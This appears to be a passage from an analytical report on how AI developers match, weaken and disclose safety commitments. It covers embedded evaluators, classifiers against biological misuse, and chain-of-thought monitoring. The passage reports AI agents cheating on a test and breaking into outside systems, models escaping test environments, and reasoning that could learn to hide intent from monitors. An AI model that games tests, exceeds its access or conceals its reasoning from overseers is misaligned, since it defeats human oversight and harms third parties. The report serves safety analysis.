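Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. Its ambiguous test results made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act. The federal government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. And one company might be unable to achieve the most demanding safeguards alone. The think tank RAND had said that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

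Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining its highest safety levels loosely enough to meet easily. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That is a good reason not to pretend to have a strict policy, but it doesn't show that a weaker one is safe. If no company can yet protect a very dangerous model, that is also a reason not to build it.

Another objection to the change is that other people had relied on the promise to pause. Anthropic had wanted rivals to copy its policy, and any rival that accepted limits partly because Anthropic had done so now has less reason to keep them. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping would hurt the developer's business, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the levels at which it expected that harm. Employees, customers and lawmakers may reasonably trust its next promise less.

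In Anthropic's defence, the promise had been conditional since at least October 2024, because the competitor clause already let the company lower its safeguards. Announcing the change in advance was also better than keeping a commitment on paper and breaking it during a crisis. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have paused while a rival caught up, so the damage to its credibility is easier to establish than any loss of protection.

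In its announcement, Anthropic presents the stricter list as recommendations for the industry. It might have lost less by promising to follow the list if its rivals did. A company that promises to adopt a costly safeguard as soon as its two closest rivals do gives each of them a reason to agree, as in the earlier example of companies that gain more when they adopt together.

Anthropic has revised the policy again since February. Version 3.1 made only five material changes to version 3.0.

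### How companies describe their own revisions

The count of changes in version 3.1 comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study of how frontier safety frameworks change and how much of the change companies disclose. Zhu also compared the 69 commitments in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy with version 3.0. For 56 of them, Anthropic had weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or to its non-binding recommendations. It had strengthened four, left nine materially the same, and added 26 new ones.

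For the wider study, Zhu collected every public version that could be found of twelve developers' frameworks, 43 documents in all. Seven developers had issued at least one revised version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of these revisions, counting as a commitment any statement that bound the company to a practice, from "must" to "may". Zhu classed a change as material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, who was responsible or what would trigger it. Zhu then checked whether a reader of the company's own explanation would learn of each change. Companies had published explanations for eight of the twelve revisions. The other four revisions were from xAI, which had published none.

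| Material changes in the eight explained revisions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The company identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| The company gave only a partial description, such as the general kind of commitment | 134 | 34% |
| The company did not mention the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure of 64% is the sum of the last two rows. The 30% is safer to quote as evidence of undisclosed change, because an attentive reader would at least know where to look in the cases in the middle row.

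Some of the omissions are important. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, such as by doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace. It replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", which is much harder to test, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. In the next version it kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and it left this change out of its twelve-item list of changes.

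Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it elsewhere. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and including them lowers the share to 48% of all material changes. New commitments are not necessarily as valuable as the ones companies removed, and a third of them come from a single revision by Meta. The 75% also includes commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which the coding rules counted as weakened. Leaving out these mixed cases reduces it to 70%.

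Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. They did not fully identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. This may not be deliberate, since the people who write the explanations may be keen to describe what is new. The difference is also expected under Meyer and Rowan's theory that organisations display the structures that make them look respectable.

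Claude, Anthropic's language model, did most of the coding. It made a first pass through all 710 commitments, and Zhu individually reviewed 244 of them before further checks. The repeat codings that tested reliability also used Claude models, so Zhu was the only human coder. On a sample of fifty items, two other Claude models agreed well about which changes were material but less well about whether companies had announced them fully or only partly. They put the share that companies had not fully identified at 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58% for the same sample. A different coder would probably get similar results, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

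Laws do not yet ensure that companies fully disclose changes to their safety frameworks. California requires a large developer to publish a materially changed framework within thirty days and justify the change. The European code requires a list of changes that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either rule with a general description. Among revisions that came with an explanation, companies failed to fully identify 60% of changes in the three made before California's law took effect and 67% in the five made afterwards. These are too few revisions to show that the law made no difference. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies showing every edit for some of its revisions, but not for version 3.0.

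Incomplete explanations of changes to safety commitments may encourage competitors to lower their standards together. OpenAI's policy staff can easily compare two versions of Google DeepMind's framework line by line, while journalists and customers mostly rely on the announcement. A company could therefore copy a rival's weakened commitment before the public noticed the change.

### The promises of September 2026

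The companies had a strong reason to make new safety promises in the autumn of 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had escaped test environments and entered outside organisations' systems.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded with the same promise that day. The matching promises are better evidence of imitation than the frameworks' publication dates, because the summer's incidents can explain why both companies wanted to reassure the public but are unlikely to explain why they chose the same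 measure on the same day.

The promise was significant because most outside testing had started too late. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, explained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack had arisen much earlier in development. Outsiders who see only a finished model also can't check whether a company monitors all its internal uses or what it does when a model misbehaves.

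Three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it was expected to set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and to certify outside auditors. Reports at that stage did not say how it would enforce its standards.

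On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

A different group signed a separate declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed it when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce it.

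### What the companies had done by December 2026

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

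METR's arrangement is closer to what Amodei promised. On 15 October, 33 days after his essay, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving six METR evaluators employee-like access. They have company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this as the highest of three levels of access. Anthropic placed the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio at the lowest level, where evaluators carry out narrower reviews and need the company's approval to publish.

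OpenAI announced on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise, that it had signed its own agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its terms for Apollo's team are noticeably tighter than Anthropic's terms for METR.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Conversations with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, apart from a few excluded subjects | Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
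| Publication | Anthropic cannot block a report | Apollo will publish two reports, but needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to use what staff say |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on the limits | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions and other limits affect its conclusions |

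The other three agreements are with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR can set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

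Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations assessing OpenAI seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

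Apollo had argued in September that meaningful testing requires the same access an employee has. Seven weeks later it accepted less, and called the result *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This may have been sensible, since six people who can examine unreleased models and training records will learn much more than a team that receives a finished model, and Apollo kept the right to explain publicly what it could not check. But OpenAI had little reason to offer more access, because its evaluators were willing to start without it.

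The White House accord may also have weakened Altman's promise of 12 September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the new assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention the promise, and thinks the programme plausibly meets the accord but falls short of the promise. The accord may have raised standards at the less active signatories while giving OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

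Progress on the accord was slower. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed that each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date. The accord now had deadlines, as the carmakers' pledge did. It is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but hard to compare what the auditors find without a common test like the carmakers'.

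### How competition law limits cooperation

Under American competition law, quickly matching a rival's safety promise is legally safer than planning one jointly. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI decided by itself to match Anthropic's promise, it made no such agreement. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Supreme Court held that companies do not break the law merely by behaving in the same way.

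A standards body involves an agreement among the companies, but courts usually accept such agreements if their benefits outweigh the harm to competition. The companies would have to avoid designing standards that exclude smaller rivals. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code, and the Supreme Court refused to exempt this from competition law. Developers of open-weight models might make a similar complaint if the new body required safeguards that only a company controlling access to its model could provide.

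Agreeing to slow down would be riskier. Amodei's essay also called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and a joint delay could look like an agreement to limit supply. A good safety argument might not be a sufficient defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

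This suspicion is reasonable because rivals who meet to agree on a safety measure can also agree that none of them will adopt it first. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The companies had presented their cooperation as a way to develop that equipment, and they settled without a trial.

Government oversight would reduce the risk of competition lawsuits. The new authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, and this supervision protects much of FINRA's work from such lawsuits. A purely private body would not have the same protection. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order lacked support within the administration. The companies could still ask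 the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, or Congress could pass an exemption.

### When matching raises standards and when it lowers them

Matching among the leading companies has both strengthened and weakened their safety commitments. OpenAI would probably not have let four outside organisations into its offices by November 2026 if Anthropic had not made its promise in September, although the Hugging Face attack, and later a lawsuit by California, also put pressure on OpenAI. But clauses tying safety commitments to competitors' behaviour spread within six months, and Anthropic cited the difficulty of acting alone when it weakened its policy.

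Whether companies raise or lower their safety standards seems to depend partly on whom they compare themselves with. When Anthropic makes a popular promise, journalists ask OpenAI why it hasn't done the same, so the most ambitious company sets the standard. A clause that ties a company's commitments to its competitors' conduct lets the least careful company set it instead. The size of the sacrifice also matters. A company of OpenAI's size can easily provide a few desks for evaluators, while a pause could lose it the lead. Companies are therefore likely to follow more careful rivals on measures that are easy to see and require little sacrifice, and less careful rivals on measures that require a lot.

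Even when companies raise their safety commitments to match a rival's, the commitment can weaken as it spreads. OpenAI matched Anthropic's words within a day, but took about a month longer to act on them and gave its evaluators less access. If a third company copies OpenAI's version, the usual meaning of "embedded evaluator" will be weaker than the one Amodei proposed. The company that moves first can reduce this risk by publishing its exact terms, so that others can see what a full match would require.

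Embedded evaluators could also make it harder for a company to justify lowering its safeguards to match a rival's. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may learn far more about each company's safeguards than the other can. If both companies allowed it, METR could check a claim that one had weaker safeguards before the other used a competitor clause to lower its own, so suspicion alone would not be enough.

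## Safeguards against biological misuse, 2025 to 2026

A company can match a rival's promise within a day, but it needs months to build a technical safeguard. In May 2025 Anthropic added classifiers to its newest model, Claude Opus 4. These separate AI models screen requests and answers for help with biological weapons. OpenAI launched a similar system two months later. Both companies have had more trouble keeping a model's written reasoning hidden from the systems that grade the model during training, even though this practice doesn't require them to build anything.

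### How the classifiers work

The method below comes from Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's account of the safeguards on Claude Opus 4:

1. Staff write a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into three types: prohibited, clearly acceptable, and a middle group that may be acceptable but could also help someone make a weapon.
2. They generate artificial examples of requests and answers for each type.
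3. They train a language model on these examples to block the harmful exchanges and let the others through.

The finished classifiers check each request and monitor the main model's answer as it is written, so they can stop the answer partway. Anthropic concentrates on preventing universal jailbreaks rather than hiding single facts, because its advisers expected that someone making a weapon would need help many times over a long period. Universal jailbreaks are techniques that reliably get past a model's safeguards on question after question. Anthropic can exempt vetted organisations whose legitimate research would otherwise set off the classifiers.

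OpenAI first used its version on ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a fast classifier decides whether a message is about biology, and if it is, a slower reasoning model judges whether it is safe. In tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology-related content, and about a quarter of what it flagged had nothing to do with biology. These false alarms do little harm because the second model makes the final decision. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI also trains the main model to refuse, so a dangerous answer has to get past both that training and the two-step check.

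### Who deployed them and who tested them

| Date | Model | What the developer reported | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Classifiers on requests and answers, at first only for biological weapons | Researchers in a bug bounty, which pays people who find weaknesses |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Two-step system on all of the agent's traffic | FAR.AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
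| August 2025 | GPT-5's reasoning model (OpenAI) | The safeguards OpenAI requires at its High threshold for biology | The UK institute |
| December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Month-long trial of a cheaper two-step system on real traffic | Paid testers; the same three organisations tested various versions |

At least two companies had therefore adopted the method by the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind also strengthened its protections against biological misuse that year, but it may have done so without classifiers. All twelve companies with frameworks promise some safeguard for released models, but that promise is too general to count as adopting the method.

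The UK institute had far more access than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the monitoring model's reasoning. By OpenAI's account, the institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all of them. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT agent and found three partial weaknesses. FAR.AI thought the agent was more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

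Developers can enforce classifiers only on models they run themselves, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out. Developers also can't ban users, watch for patterns of misuse or patch a weakness in copies that people already have. DeepSeek and Z.ai, which had no framework in mid-2026, may still screen requests on their own websites, but that does little to stop someone who runs their models elsewhere. Amazon has a framework, but the same limits apply to the open-weight models it releases. Protection that stays with a downloaded copy has to be part of the model itself, and people with enough skill can often train it away.

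### What the classifiers cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that an early version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model. It also led to about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared four of Anthropic's systems.

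| System | Added computing (last generation = 100) | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers, the cheaper one first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe produced the last large reduction in computation. As the main model works, it produces many internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight, sums the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes almost no extra computation because the main model has already calculated the activations. In the third system, the first classifier read everything and accounted for about 77% of the computation. The probe removed nearly all of that. It also passed on only 5.5%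 of traffic to the second step, compared with about 10% before, so the remaining computation fell by almost half.

If the last-generation system added about as much computing as the early version, the newest one adds a little under 1%. This estimate is rough because the two older systems were not identical.

Cunningham and colleagues measured a fall in refusals from 0.073% for the last generation to 0.050%. They also compare the 0.05% with an earlier figure of 0.38%, but this makes the fall look larger than it was, because one figure counts queries and the other conversations. Some of the refused queries were presumably dangerous, so the share of wrong refusals must be below 0.050%.

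The average refusal rate across all users doesn't show how often the system refuses biologists. If one query in a hundred were about biology and all the refusals were among those queries, the system would refuse 5% of biology queries. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

The newer system costs less to run and does not seem to be weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the older rate, they would have expected to find about four, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none.

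OpenAI adopted classifiers six months before Anthropic published a design that needed less computing, so the lower computing requirement can't explain OpenAI's decision. Unlike the steel companies that waited for a new furnace to get cheaper, the first two adopters used classifiers while they still needed a lot of computing. The more efficient design may have mattered more for extending the method to other models. Cunningham and colleagues write that the first version's computing requirements and refusals had limited its use.

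Cheaper classifiers may help smaller developers less than larger ones. The cost of running a classifier rises with traffic, so a company with few users never paid much for it. Such a company still has to hire experts on biological weapons and pay people to attack the system, and these costs depend little on the number of users.

### Imitation or a shared threshold

OpenAI's launch came two months after Anthropic's, but OpenAI had begun work on its safeguards too early to be responding to that launch. It wrote in July 2025 that they built on more than a year of work on biological and chemical risk. The UK institute began attacking them in May, the month in which Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4. OpenAI may have learned something from Sharma and colleagues' paper, which came out in January 2025.

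A common cause fits the dates better. Both companies' models approached the capability thresholds in their frameworks at about the same time. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI acted without being sure. It treated ChatGPT agent as having reached the High threshold, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI gave the same reason for protecting GPT-5's reasoning model. Since both frameworks required safeguards at these thresholds, similar models would have led to similar decisions even if neither company had known the other's plans.

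Imitation could still have made OpenAI more cautious. Its test results were ambiguous, so it could have waited for clearer evidence. Once Anthropic had acted on a mere possibility, OpenAI would have found it harder to justify waiting. This is speculation, but a rival's example is most likely to matter when a company's own evidence doesn't settle what it should do.

Anthropic and OpenAI also shared advisers. SecureBio helped both work out how someone might use AI to make a weapon, and the UK and US institutes and FAR.AI tested safeguards at both. Similar ideas could have reached the two companies through these organisations without either copying the other.

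Some of the influence may have run from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic's later systems screen everything with a check that uses little compute and closely examine only what looks suspicious, as OpenAI's had done since July 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's system and note that its first step looks for a topic, while theirs looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. The citation shows that they knew of OpenAI's design, but not that they took the idea from it, since engineers have long combined quick and thorough checks in this way.

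To separate imitation from a common cause, a researcher would want to know when each company first assigned staff and computing to the work. A start soon after worrying test results would suggest that the company was responding to the capability threshold, while a start soon after a rival's announcement would suggest imitation. Exceptions would be just as informative. Capability could not explain why a company adopted classifiers while its models were still far below the threshold. If a company did nothing after its models passed the threshold, capability alone would not be enough to cause adoption.

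In the tetracycline data, researchers could compare doctors within the same month. A similar study of AI developers would compare those whose models were equally capable at the same date but who had different amounts of contact with earlier adopters. Only about three companies are near the frontier at any time, so internal documents would be more useful than statistics.

### Leaving written reasoning alone

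FAR.AI noted that OpenAI's biological safeguards were stronger because they monitored the agent's reasoning as well as its final answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. A monitor that reads these steps can sometimes detect the model's aim, such as cheating on a test.

Developers can easily damage this source of evidence. In reinforcement learning (RL), an automated grader often determines the rewards by scoring the model's work. If the grader can see the reasoning and gives a low score whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat, the model may learn not to cheat, or it may just learn not to write the plan down. Both would look like an improvement. As a precaution, developers can keep the reasoning hidden from the grader, but they then give up a tempting way to make a model appear safer.

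In July 2025, researchers from many organisations published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Magic, which are half of the twelve companies with frameworks. All of them signed as individuals, so the paper does not commit their employers to anything.

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They don't call for a ban on grading the reasoning. They would accept a slightly less effective monitor if grading made a model much safer, and they warn that a firm commitment not to grade the reasoning might rule out better safety methods.

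### Who has kept to it

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed lapses. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, reviewed Anthropic's lapses in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A technical error let graders see the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and it also affected two earlier models. A separate, much smaller error affected one of those two, Claude Opus 4.6. Graders also saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

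In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then disclosed that it had built a tool to detect such errors, searched its past training runs and found several affected models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* gives a figure of 1.5% of episodes for the affected grader in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had not known about the errors until it looked, so outsiders had little chance of noticing them.

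The lapses are easier to understand given how many people have to act. A single team can build a classifier and put it around a finished model, but keeping reasoning away from graders requires every group that creates training tasks to get it right every time. Like the surgical checklist, this practice depends on many people carrying it out after management has decided on it. Redwood Research guesses that many groups at Anthropic were working in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all.

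OpenAI has made the clearest public commitment since then. In September 2026 it proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning under which automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added in November that the company measures monitorability during training and before deployment. Anthropic has been open about its errors, but Redwood Research notes that readable reasoning was not central to Anthropic's safety case at the time.

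A company can keep a model's reasoning away from graders and still find that the reasoning becomes harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research. Redwood Research warns against focusing only on graders, because a model can also learn misleading reasoning from earlier models' outputs, and rewarding good-looking answers can affect the reasoning that precedes them.

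Astra's design has also raised concerns about monitoring the model's reasoning. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that part of the model passes information through the same layers several times without writing any text in between. Studies have found that this technique can match a standard design with 50% to 90% less computing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible, but he expects monitoring to become harder for other reasons.

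Several of the experts Kahn interviewed or quoted were less worried about Astra than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Both men had signed the 2025 position paper. Competition therefore affects the two practices in opposite ways. Companies have less reason to go without classifiers when they cost less to run, while more efficient alternatives to written reasoning put a company at a greater disadvantage if it keeps its model's thinking readable.

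### What outsiders can check

An outsider can test a classifier by trying to get past it, but cannot tell from a finished model what its graders had access to during training. The closest substitute is to measure how much can be learned from the model's reasoning. OpenAI has published tests for this that other developers can use, although some depend on private data.

Good scores on such tests are only partly reassuring, because a model might learn to leave out a rare remark about a harmful goal without any change in its score. OpenAI's scores stayed fairly steady during the affected training, and Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the lapse had caused. Redwood Research thought it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the model had learned to suppress such remarks, but could not rule it out, partly because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training confidential.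 It also said that the published evidence would not convince someone who distrusted the company.

For a simple check inside a company, Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of episodes were affected, an inspector would almost certainly find one. If 1.5% were affected, the chance of finding one would be about 78%, or 99% with 300 examples. Anthropic's smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so reading 100 examples would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. An automated test could cover many more cases by changing only the reasoning and checking whether the grade changes. Redwood Research estimates that one person could have set up a fairly reliable process at Anthropic in a couple of weeks.

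Outsiders can do this only if the terms of their access allow it. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine its monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could see internal code but agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

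Under its later agreement, Apollo Research is assessing four claims, including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert its safeguards. Mowshowitz quotes terms that give Apollo relevant training data and records of interventions during training, so Apollo may be able to check what the graders saw.
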